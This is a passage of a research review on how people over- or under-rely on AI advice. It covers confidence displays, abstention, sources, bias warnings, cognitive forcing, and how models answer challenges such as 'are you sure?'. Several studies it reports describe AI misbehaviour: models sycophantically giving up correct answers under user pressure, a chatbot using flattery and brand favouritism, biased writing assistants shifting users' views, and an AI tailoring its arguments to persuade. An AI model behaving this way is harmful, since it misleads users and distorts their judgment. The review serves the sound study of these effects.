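Visual explanations, which labelled the foods in each picture, did not help people drop wrong suggestions. The paper gives inconsistent p-values for their effect on accuracy (0.018 in one passage and 0.673 in another), but its abstract and discussion describe them as ineffective. Asking participants to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, which Chen and colleagues call human feedback, brought no significant gain (p = 0.674). One participant reported having "already made my mind up" by then.

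Questions posed by the AI did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), and the paper describes their effect on reliance as an improvement in one section and a deterioration in another. However, the questions could expose errors. One participant noticed that the AI kept mentioning a pizza that was not on the plate, and another said this mistake made them want to choose the other meal.

These results are preliminary because each design had only 18 participants. Chen and colleagues also report no direct comparison of accuracy between the designs, so a significant gain with one design but not with another does not show that the first is better.

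Some of the improvement with the confidence display may also have come from hints that a real system would not provide. Next to the AI's confidence, participants saw an estimate of their own chance of being right. GPT-4o produced this estimate from their earlier choices, but its prompt also included the correct answer to the current question. A low figure could therefore have hinted that the meal a participant preferred was the wrong one.

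One participant "wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level". That doubt was reasonable, because the researchers had asked the AI to write a confidence percentage beside its choice, and they do not report how often the AI was right at each confidence level.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers made certainty uninformative by choosing the claims so that half of the verdicts were right at both high and low certainty. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

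The percentages were also hard to interpret. Warren and colleagues derived them from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible answers. For example, the AI judged false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Readers who mistook this figure for the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true.

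These experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, so the results do not show how well the newest models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Designers have to test that match on questions with known answers, ideally of the kind their users will ask, and test it again whenever they change the model. Uninformative displays may be one reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing confidence.

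### When the AI gives no answer

A system can also withhold its doubtful answers, which researchers call abstention. In the example above, the AI would answer only the 60 questions on which it was confident. The user would still get 84 right without interpreting a percentage, and she would have no anchor for the other 40. But abstention would hurt a user who was right only 60% of the time. She would get 78 right (54 + 24), compared with 80 if she saw and accepted every answer.

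*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. The analysis covered 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their choice.

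About half of the participants had an AI that always gave advice. The others read that their AI would advise them when its input was likely to be useful, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed only "No advice available". On each of the last two decisions, both AIs recommended a good option the participant had not chosen.

Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes abstained accepted 53.3% of these final recommendations, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI had always advised. Among the other 340, the rates were 68.1% with the abstaining AI and 73.4% with the AI that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on acceptance among the self-rated experts than among the others.

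Abstention seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was poor, those whose AI always gave advice accepted 57% of its corrections early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 61% before the first abstention and 67% afterwards.

The pattern depended on how skilled people thought they were, and it disappeared when the researchers used the quality of participants' first choices instead of their self-ratings. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who feel competent find it tiring to keep reconciling advice with their own opinions, while people who feel less competent miss the help when it is absent. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), and the others reported the same effort with both AIs. But the researchers estimate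 that the reduction in effort raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

These results concern under-reliance. Every recommendation was sound, so the experiment could not show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice. The AI also abstained at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of experiencing abstention from the effect of any improvement in the advice. In practice, abstention reduces anchoring on wrong answers only if the system can identify which answers are likely to be wrong, which again requires informative confidence.

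### Sources and evidence

Users can check an answer against its sources, but with only a confidence figure they have to take the AI's reliability on trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people rely on a language model's answers. They first had people think aloud while reading the answers, then tested the features that seemed to matter.

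Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A remedy with both of these effects makes people more accurate, no matter how often the AI is right.

This result is surprising because, as Warren and colleagues point out, participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than their contents. But a credible name alone should make a wrong answer more convincing too. The fall in over-reliance is easier to explain if some people opened the links and found that they contradicted the answer, or if seeing sources made people think more carefully, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest.

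The researchers had also checked that the sources contained correct information. A chatbot's own sources may be less dependable, since language models often invent references. A user who doesn't open the links cannot tell whether the sources are dependable.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that inconsistencies within an explanation can reduce over-reliance on wrong answers. For example, an answer might name one river as the longer of two and then give a greater length for the other. Designers can't count on wrong answers to contain such contradictions, but they could leave in or highlight the ones that appear.

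Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by putting the two documents behind each verdict on the same page, where participants could reveal them with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with external links, people clicked in 7–28% of cases. Convenience probably accounts for much of the difference, but the task also encouraged checking, since participants had to decide whether a verdict was ready to use or needed more research.

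In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gap of about 38 percentage points is much larger than the 11 points in Mishra and colleagues' experiment with car adverts, where people had no source documents to check. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed. Every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment had evidence, so the results do not show how much of the gap was due to the documents.

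One group read reasons for the AI's verdict, another read reasons for its level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The third group was more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57%), so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. That did not noticeably increase over-reliance, possibly because the explanations quoted the evidence and readers could compare the two.

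Even these fairly selective users spent time checking right verdicts. At the same rates, with an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would send 21 right verdicts and 13 wrong ones out of every hundred for further research, and would use seven wrong ones. Sending back a right verdict only takes time, which is less harmful than replacing it with a wrong one, but people often use an AI to save time.

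In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In three trial sessions, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. This hints that people may have little need for the AI's answer as a starting point when they have good evidence and enough time to read it.

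Evidence can mislead people as well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could pick evidence selectively or quote it out of context, which would be harder to notice in longer documents. A user who checks only the passages the AI chose still relies on the AI's judgment of what matters.

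### Warnings about bias

A warning is easier to provide than calibrated confidence or good sources. But a general notice that an AI can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to reject. A warning about a specific bias could be more useful if people were able to correct for it.

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions while they are expressing them. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards.

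Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether warnings would help. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their text. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Such questions have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers measured influence by whether participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and found that they did.

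In the second experiment, some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote, and others were told about it immediately afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This does not prove that warnings have no effect, but it is a poor result for a remedy that many AI products already use.

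One likely reason is that people did not notice anything to correct. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. As with ordinary anchors, even people who accept that a bias exists may misjudge how much it has influenced them.

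A warning also doesn't remove the AI's arguments from people's minds or supply opposing ones. On the selective-accessibility account, the AI's arguments will still be the easiest to recall. Ease of recall cannot fully explain the effect, because the same kind of suggestions had less influence when people only read them as fixed text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people working the AI's views into their own writing. A person who has just argued for a position may come to see it as their own, and a later warning about the AI then seems irrelevant. But attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so exposure must matter too.

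People may also leave an answer they know is wrong because correcting it is too much trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Warnings don't make corrections easier, though they might change people's attitude to AI.

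Finally, people may prefer the AI's version even when they know its faults. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political opinions with and without AI. AI made the writers seem more opinionated to readers, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. The researchers also used their data to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs so that developers can steer it towards better ones. This reduced the distortions that writers objected to, but also made writers less likely to accept the text.

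## Answering first and taking more time

An interface can hold back the AI's answer until the person has given their own, whereas a warning leaves people to correct for an influence they may already be under. Suppose a car buyer writes down 6,000 euros before she sees the AI's valuation of 5,200. On the selective-accessibility account, she has already recalled facts that support her own figure, such as what a neighbour paid for a similar car, so the AI's figure has less influence on what comes to mind. The 800-euro gap may also prompt her to find out which figure is wrong.

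*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) explains the remedy with a psychological model in which people start to think carefully when they notice a conflict between possible answers. They may then set their first answer aside and look for a better one, or they may try to justify it. If they justify it, their own guess becomes the anchor.

That anchor makes estimates worse when the AI is good. If the buyer's estimates are typically off by 1,000 euros and the model's by 500, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the model a weight of 0.8 and is typically off by about 450 euros. If she moves only 0.3 of the way towards the model, as people usually do with advice, her typical error is about 720 euros, which is more than the 500 she would get by adopting the model's figure without thinking. Answering first also takes time. A 30-second pause before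 each of a hundred decisions adds 50 minutes.

### More time with the AI's answer in view

If people normally stop adjusting away from an AI's answer to save effort, extra time might weaken the anchor even when they see the answer immediately. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who used ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, to predict whether the student would pass a course. The workers practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. They judged these in blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on early.

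The researchers took eight students whom the AI had classified correctly and reversed its predictions, so that participants had good reason to disagree. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted slope was 0.01 per second, a rise of 15 percentage points over the 15 extra seconds. Its 95% interval is 0.001 to 0.018, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 points.

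For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. More time therefore seems to have made them reject planted errors without making them more sceptical in general. But seven of those 28 predictions were the AI's own errors, and disagreement should have risen if time had helped people catch them. The planted errors were reversed predictions, which contradict what the student's record suggests, so a careful reader can spot them. When the AI makes its own error, the record may be misleading, and studying it for longer may not help.

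Rastogi and colleagues then considered how to divide a limited amount of time between cases. They assume that more time makes people more accurate when the AI has low confidence, and less accurate when it has high confidence, because people may talk themselves out of a right answer. Under this assumption, high-confidence predictions should get the minimum time, leaving the rest for low-confidence ones. For example, if there are 700 seconds for 40 students and the AI has low confidence in half of its predictions, each high-confidence prediction might get 10 seconds and each low-confidence one 25.

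A second experiment tested this division with 479 participants in five groups. The AI used seven facts about each student, and participants saw three more that the AI did not have.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
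| AI, time based on confidence | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, time based on confidence, with a confidence label | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time on doubtful cases made almost no difference unless participants also saw a label that gave the AI's confidence as "low" or "high". Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether the label would have worked alone, because no group saw it without the extra time.

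The benefit was also too small to change the overall result. The AI was right for 60% of all students and 70% of the confident cases, so ten of the 40 cases were doubtful ones that it got wrong. An improvement of six to eight percentage points on those ten should have raised overall accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points. The group with the label was only 0.4 to 0.9 points ahead of the other AI groups, so its members probably did worse on other cases.

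Unexplained time limits may have made people trust the AI less. Participants who had only 10 seconds for confident predictions and saw no label agreed with 84% of those predictions, compared with 88% in the group with constant time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses, which came only with low-confidence predictions, made the AI seem worse than it was. The label reduced this effect.

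The strongest sign of anchoring is the comparison with people who had no AI. On the AI's doubtful errors, people without AI were right 61.8% of the time, while those who had the same 25 seconds and saw the AI's prediction without a label were right 37.5% of the time. But Collins's objection applies here too, because the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate.

### Making people stop and think

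In both of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer from the start. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied designs that delay it. They took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors' routine judgments. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click a button to see it.

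The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers compared the three forcing designs with two that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately and one without AI. They randomly assigned each participant two designs from these six and three exploratory ones whose results they do not report.

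When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the ingredient it had picked 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing removed only part of the harm.

Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It must therefore have lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals where the AI was right. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would reduce overall accuracy by two to three points.

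Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like the most protective designs least. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but these designs did not significantly reduce their trust or their willingness to use the system. The conclusion rests more on a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

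Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") more than others. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But on the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. In a later study of AI-assisted loan approvals, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait.

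*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 paper on depression care, pointed out that nobody had explored how cognitive forcing might affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *Scientific Reports*, with 373 participants who made decisions about the risk of violence. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

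One possible reason is that a biased recommendation may not look wrong in any single case. Someone who pauses over one patient may still find a warning of violence plausible, because people can see the bias only by comparing many patients from different groups.

An earlier experiment on mental health crises had more success with a change in wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but a biased system's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased. A flag leaves the choice of response to the person, with no recommended action to anchor on.

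Designers can also have people complete part of the AI's reasoning. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues they worked less well than the complete solution. This fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since half a route is harder to check than a whole one.

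More effort did not clearly help in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment either. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Participants followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations when they had no protection and 53.7% when a separate program warned them as each tactic appeared. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Repeated interruptions may distract people from the task. The researchers measured only responses to manipulative recommendations, so they could not tell whether the warnings also put people off good ones.

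### Help before or after a first attempt

Hussein Keke and colleagues tested the order more directly, with 130 people in Britain and two puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors after the host opens one that hides no prize. Switching wins two times out of three, though most people expect it to make no difference.

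Each puzzle had five possible answers. One group had no help, and another could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT from the start. The answer-first group could try each puzzle alone before getting the same help. This first attempt was optional, but participants skipped it only once.

| Hypothesis | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate help is better than no help | 48.8% right, compared with 33.0% | 0.041 |
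| Help after a first attempt is better than no help | 66.7%, compared with 33.0% | below 0.001 |
| Help after a first attempt is better than immediate help | 66.7%, compared with 48.8% | 0.029 |
| People improve on their own first attempts | from 38.5% to 66.7% | below 0.001 |
| People ask more questions after a first attempt | 1.33 per person, compared with 0.63 | 0.011 |

The researchers count all five hypotheses as confirmed, but they did not adjust the three group comparisons for multiple testing. With a common adjustment, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, only the answer-first group's advantage over people without help remains significant.

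ChatGPT's replies were always right, so the experiment tested under-reliance, not anchoring on wrong answers. Participants with immediate help asked only 26 questions over 82 attempts, so they gave most of their answers without consulting ChatGPT. Those who had already tried a puzzle asked 52 questions over 78 attempts. The first attempt may simply have shown them that the puzzle was harder than it looked, which led them to ask for help. They also had a second chance at each puzzle, and being asked again may have suggested that their first answer was wrong. A group that tried twice without AI would have shown how much the second chance mattered.

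In writing tasks, answering first means writing a draft before reading the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026) did not test this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, but their results suggest why it might matter. They asked 47 people to write about a short story and measured how closely each text resembled an AI's suggestion. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was more similar to it in wording and sentiment. For a more creative task, the AI provided only key points and a structure. Because the form of help always changed with the task, the study cannot show whether an outline has less influence than a full text.

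### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People who are asked for a first answer often don't have one, though interfaces that ask for it are usually designed as if they do. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely say they don't know once they can see an AI's answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

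In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI and 1% when they saw its answers. In the other experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI, and having it available had much the same effect.

Other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. They declined to answer 39% of the questions without AI and 7% with it, so the incentive restored only a small part of the willingness to say "I don't know". At these rates, people who saw the AI's answers would lose an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while people without AI would lose less than one cent.

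The AI's answers also replaced correct ones. Without money at stake, participants answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 7% when they saw its answers. In an earlier experiment in the series, participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave, whose participants became less accurate but more confident when they consulted an AI that made mistakes.

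Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these changes cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that, and someone who believes an AI is usually right about films has good reason to answer after reading its suggestion, even if they would have declined before. The experiments show that access to an answer changes people's decision about whether they know enough, but the size of the change may depend on the AI's reputation. The researchers have not tested whether it would be as large with an AI that is usually right. Several newer models they tried were often correct on all but the hardest question.

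Their results also suggest how to ask for a first answer. Participants who had no AI and no money at stake declined to answer 36% and 44% of questions in the first two experiments, but only 17% in the experiment where they rated their confidence after every question. The share rose to 32% in the next experiment, which dropped the ratings. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. Requiring a first answer in an interface could also encourage guessing, and then leave people anchored on their guesses. A clear "I don't know" option would avoid this.

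### Order, effort and incentive

Few experiments vary only whether people see the AI's answer before or after deciding for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an AI's recommendation, but people who decide twice usually also think for longer. In their own experiment, answering first was not significantly better than waiting 30 seconds. This is weak evidence that the pause matters more than committing to an answer, because each design had few participants and people who wait may form an answer anyway.

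Getting people to put in more effort has had mixed results. More time helped people reject planted errors in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, but it hardly helped in their second when there was no confidence label. Having to write a reply brought no clear benefit in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study.

The effect of money is easier to isolate, because Marcoccia and colleagues assigned the incentive at random and kept the advice the same. In their last experiment, the incentive raised accuracy from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's answers. People without AI were right 27% of the time with or without it. Since money did not help people find new answers, it seems to have made them more willing to use what they already knew.

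The same limit probably applies to answering first and taking more time. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, people working alone were right in 61.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong and unsure, but in only 29.8% of those where it was wrong and confident. Both methods can help much more when the AI is unsure and people know something that it does not.

A designer could therefore ask users to answer first only when the AI's confidence is low and they know the subject. If the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy, this would save time and keep users from anchoring on their own poor first answers when the AI's answer is good. The designer should also explain the request to users, since unexplained pauses may have led participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study to distrust the AI's confident predictions as well.

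## Questioning, correcting and overriding the AI

A car buyer who has already seen an AI's valuation of 5,200 euros can ask the AI to defend the figure, change it to 5,800 herself, or reject it and use her own.

Questioning the AI's figure demands the least of a user, who has to judge the reply but doesn't need an alternative figure. To correct the figure, she has to know whether it is too high or too low, and roughly by how much. She also starts from the AI's number and moves away from it, which is the process that Tversky and Kahneman thought produced anchoring. To override the figure, she needs an answer of her own or another way of getting one.

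People normally question, correct or override an AI because they have a reason to object, and an anchored user has few such reasons. On the selective-accessibility account, a buyer who has just considered a price of 5,200 euros mostly recalls facts that suggest the car has a low value. A button marked "challenge" does not supply the missing facts, and many people don't look for them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a survey of Americans who had followed financial advice from AI, in which one in five acted immediately without asking a follow-up question.

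A user can ask "are you sure?" about every answer, even when she has no particular objection. How much she learns from the reply depends on the model.

### What a concession is worth

Suppose a user gives an AI's answer an 80% chance of being right, and then challenges it. The model concedes with probability a if the answer is right and b if it is wrong. After a concession, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the original answer was right at

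0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b)

If a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the probability that the original answer is right is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.10), or 76%. The original is almost as likely to be right as before, even though the model may have apologised and changed its answer. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, the probability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12), or 25%, so the original is probably wrong.

A refusal to concede raises the chance that the original answer was right from 80% to 83% with the first model and to 90% with the second. If a and b are equal, the user learns nothing from either response. If a is larger than b, a concession is evidence that the original answer was right.

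Some users will accept the model's final answer. If they challenge every answer to yes-or-no questions, a share a of the right answers become wrong and a share b of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy rises only if b/a is larger than q/(1 − q), the break-even ratio again. For a model that is right 80% of the time, b must be more than four times a. The first model's ratio is 1.25, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 58%. The second model's ratio is 12, and its accuracy would rise to 88%.

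### How models respond to "are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how ten models respond to being challenged. After a model answered a question from one of seven classification tasks, the researchers challenged it in one of five ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

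Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.9. GPT-4 had the highest ratio, giving up 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Even with GPT-4, a concession would have lowered an 80% chance that the answer was right only to 58%. Wording also mattered, as models gave up 21% of right answers when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 54% when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?"

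Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the test on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions with more recent models, though these are no longer the newest. They counted how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right. The second count understates b, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. The last column of the table therefore gives a range. The upper end assumes that the model conceded a wrong answer only when it then gave the right one, and the lower end assumes that it conceded every wrong answer.

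| Model and challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers put right | Chance that a conceded answer was right, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 5–17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 22–65% |
| Llama 4 Scout, "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 25–78% |
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 68–96% |
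| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 25–48% |
| Llama 4 Scout, "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | 43–84% |
| GPT-5.2, "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | 47–85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 74–95% |

When Gemini 3 Pro changed its answer after a user asked whether it was sure, the user had good reason to drop the original answer. Asking GPT-5.2 the same question gave the user very little information about whether its answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept its right answers when the user expressed doubt but gave up most of them when the user said they were wrong, while GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers after the milder challenge. Users therefore can't assume that different models will react to a challenge in the same way, or that one model will react similarly to different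 wording.

Two small open models also handled pushback poorly in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), giving up right answers 42% and 43% of the time and correcting wrong ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when the pressure came from other models' answers instead of a user. Unanimous wrong answers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right answers increased helpful ones, and asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably fix this.

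### Recomputing or giving in

When a model changes its answer after a user challenges it, the change may be a correction or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It may also be unrelated to the challenge, since models sometimes give a different answer when asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, accounted for this in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models. They compared each reply with one from an identical conversation without the user's objection.

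In tests on 240 moral questions, a model's response to a user's opinion barely predicted its response to a bare challenge. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge (22 points) than to the opinion (13). Across models, both kinds of objection had much larger effects on questions where the model gave differing answers when asked repeatedly. A user could check for such uncertainty without pressuring the model by asking the same question in several new conversations.

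Moral questions have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually did so by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Most of the replies with working ended at the right answer.

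Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without redoing the work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it changed right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so a change was a weak sign that the original answer had been right.

These results come from one kind of arithmetic problem, but they suggest that when a model concedes, a user should look for new working that she can check, which is worth much more than an apology. She can also improve the challenge by including evidence, such as the sale price of a similar car. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer under pressure without new information from correcting a wrong one after receiving relevant evidence. According to its title, attempts to prevent the first can impair the second. A model that never conceded would have a = 0, but b would also be 0, so no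 challenge could expose its mistakes.

### Defending a wrong answer

A model that resists pressure to change its answers may also keep its wrong answers when challenged. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, Gemini 3 Pro gave 31 wrong answers, of which 24 were still wrong after "Are you sure?" and 20 after "You are wrong!". These counts include both repeated answers and new wrong ones.

Written reasoning can make an AI's mistake harder to correct. In one experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with prepared ones. When a right answer included its full calculation, an objection raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by only 4 to 6 percentage points over no objection, compared with 17 to 32 points when the calculation was left out. But a calculation with an error in one step also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer when challenged.

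The protection was only partial. Sonnet 4.6 gave up the faulty calculation in 57% of its replies to one challenge and 38% to the other, and the sound calculation in 6% and 4%, respectively. With either pair of rates, a concession would lower an 80% chance that a calculation was sound to about 30%. However, the benefit for sound calculations was unclear on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 behaved differently, so the finding may not apply widely.

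A user may also find the AI's defence persuasive. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances while keeping the same evidence and recommendation. In this group, 59.2% changed their rankings, compared with 35.0% of the others.

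The tailoring did not detectably change how correct or trustworthy people thought the AI was, although they did feel more influenced. Users may therefore be unable to tell from their trust in a system how much a conversation has changed their views. Every ranking was defensible, so the experiment has no separate results for right and wrong advice. But participants still moved towards the rankings, which the researchers had assigned without regard to merit.

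### Conversations about AI advice

Two experiments measured the effect of conversation separately for right and wrong advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They made ten decisions, first alone and then with the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Another could browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP lists and counterfactuals. Three groups got the same explanations through conversation. The first chose questions from a menu, such as which features mattered most. The second had a version that also directed them to the features they had named as reasons for their own decision, an idea borrowed from Miller's evaluative AI. The third could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

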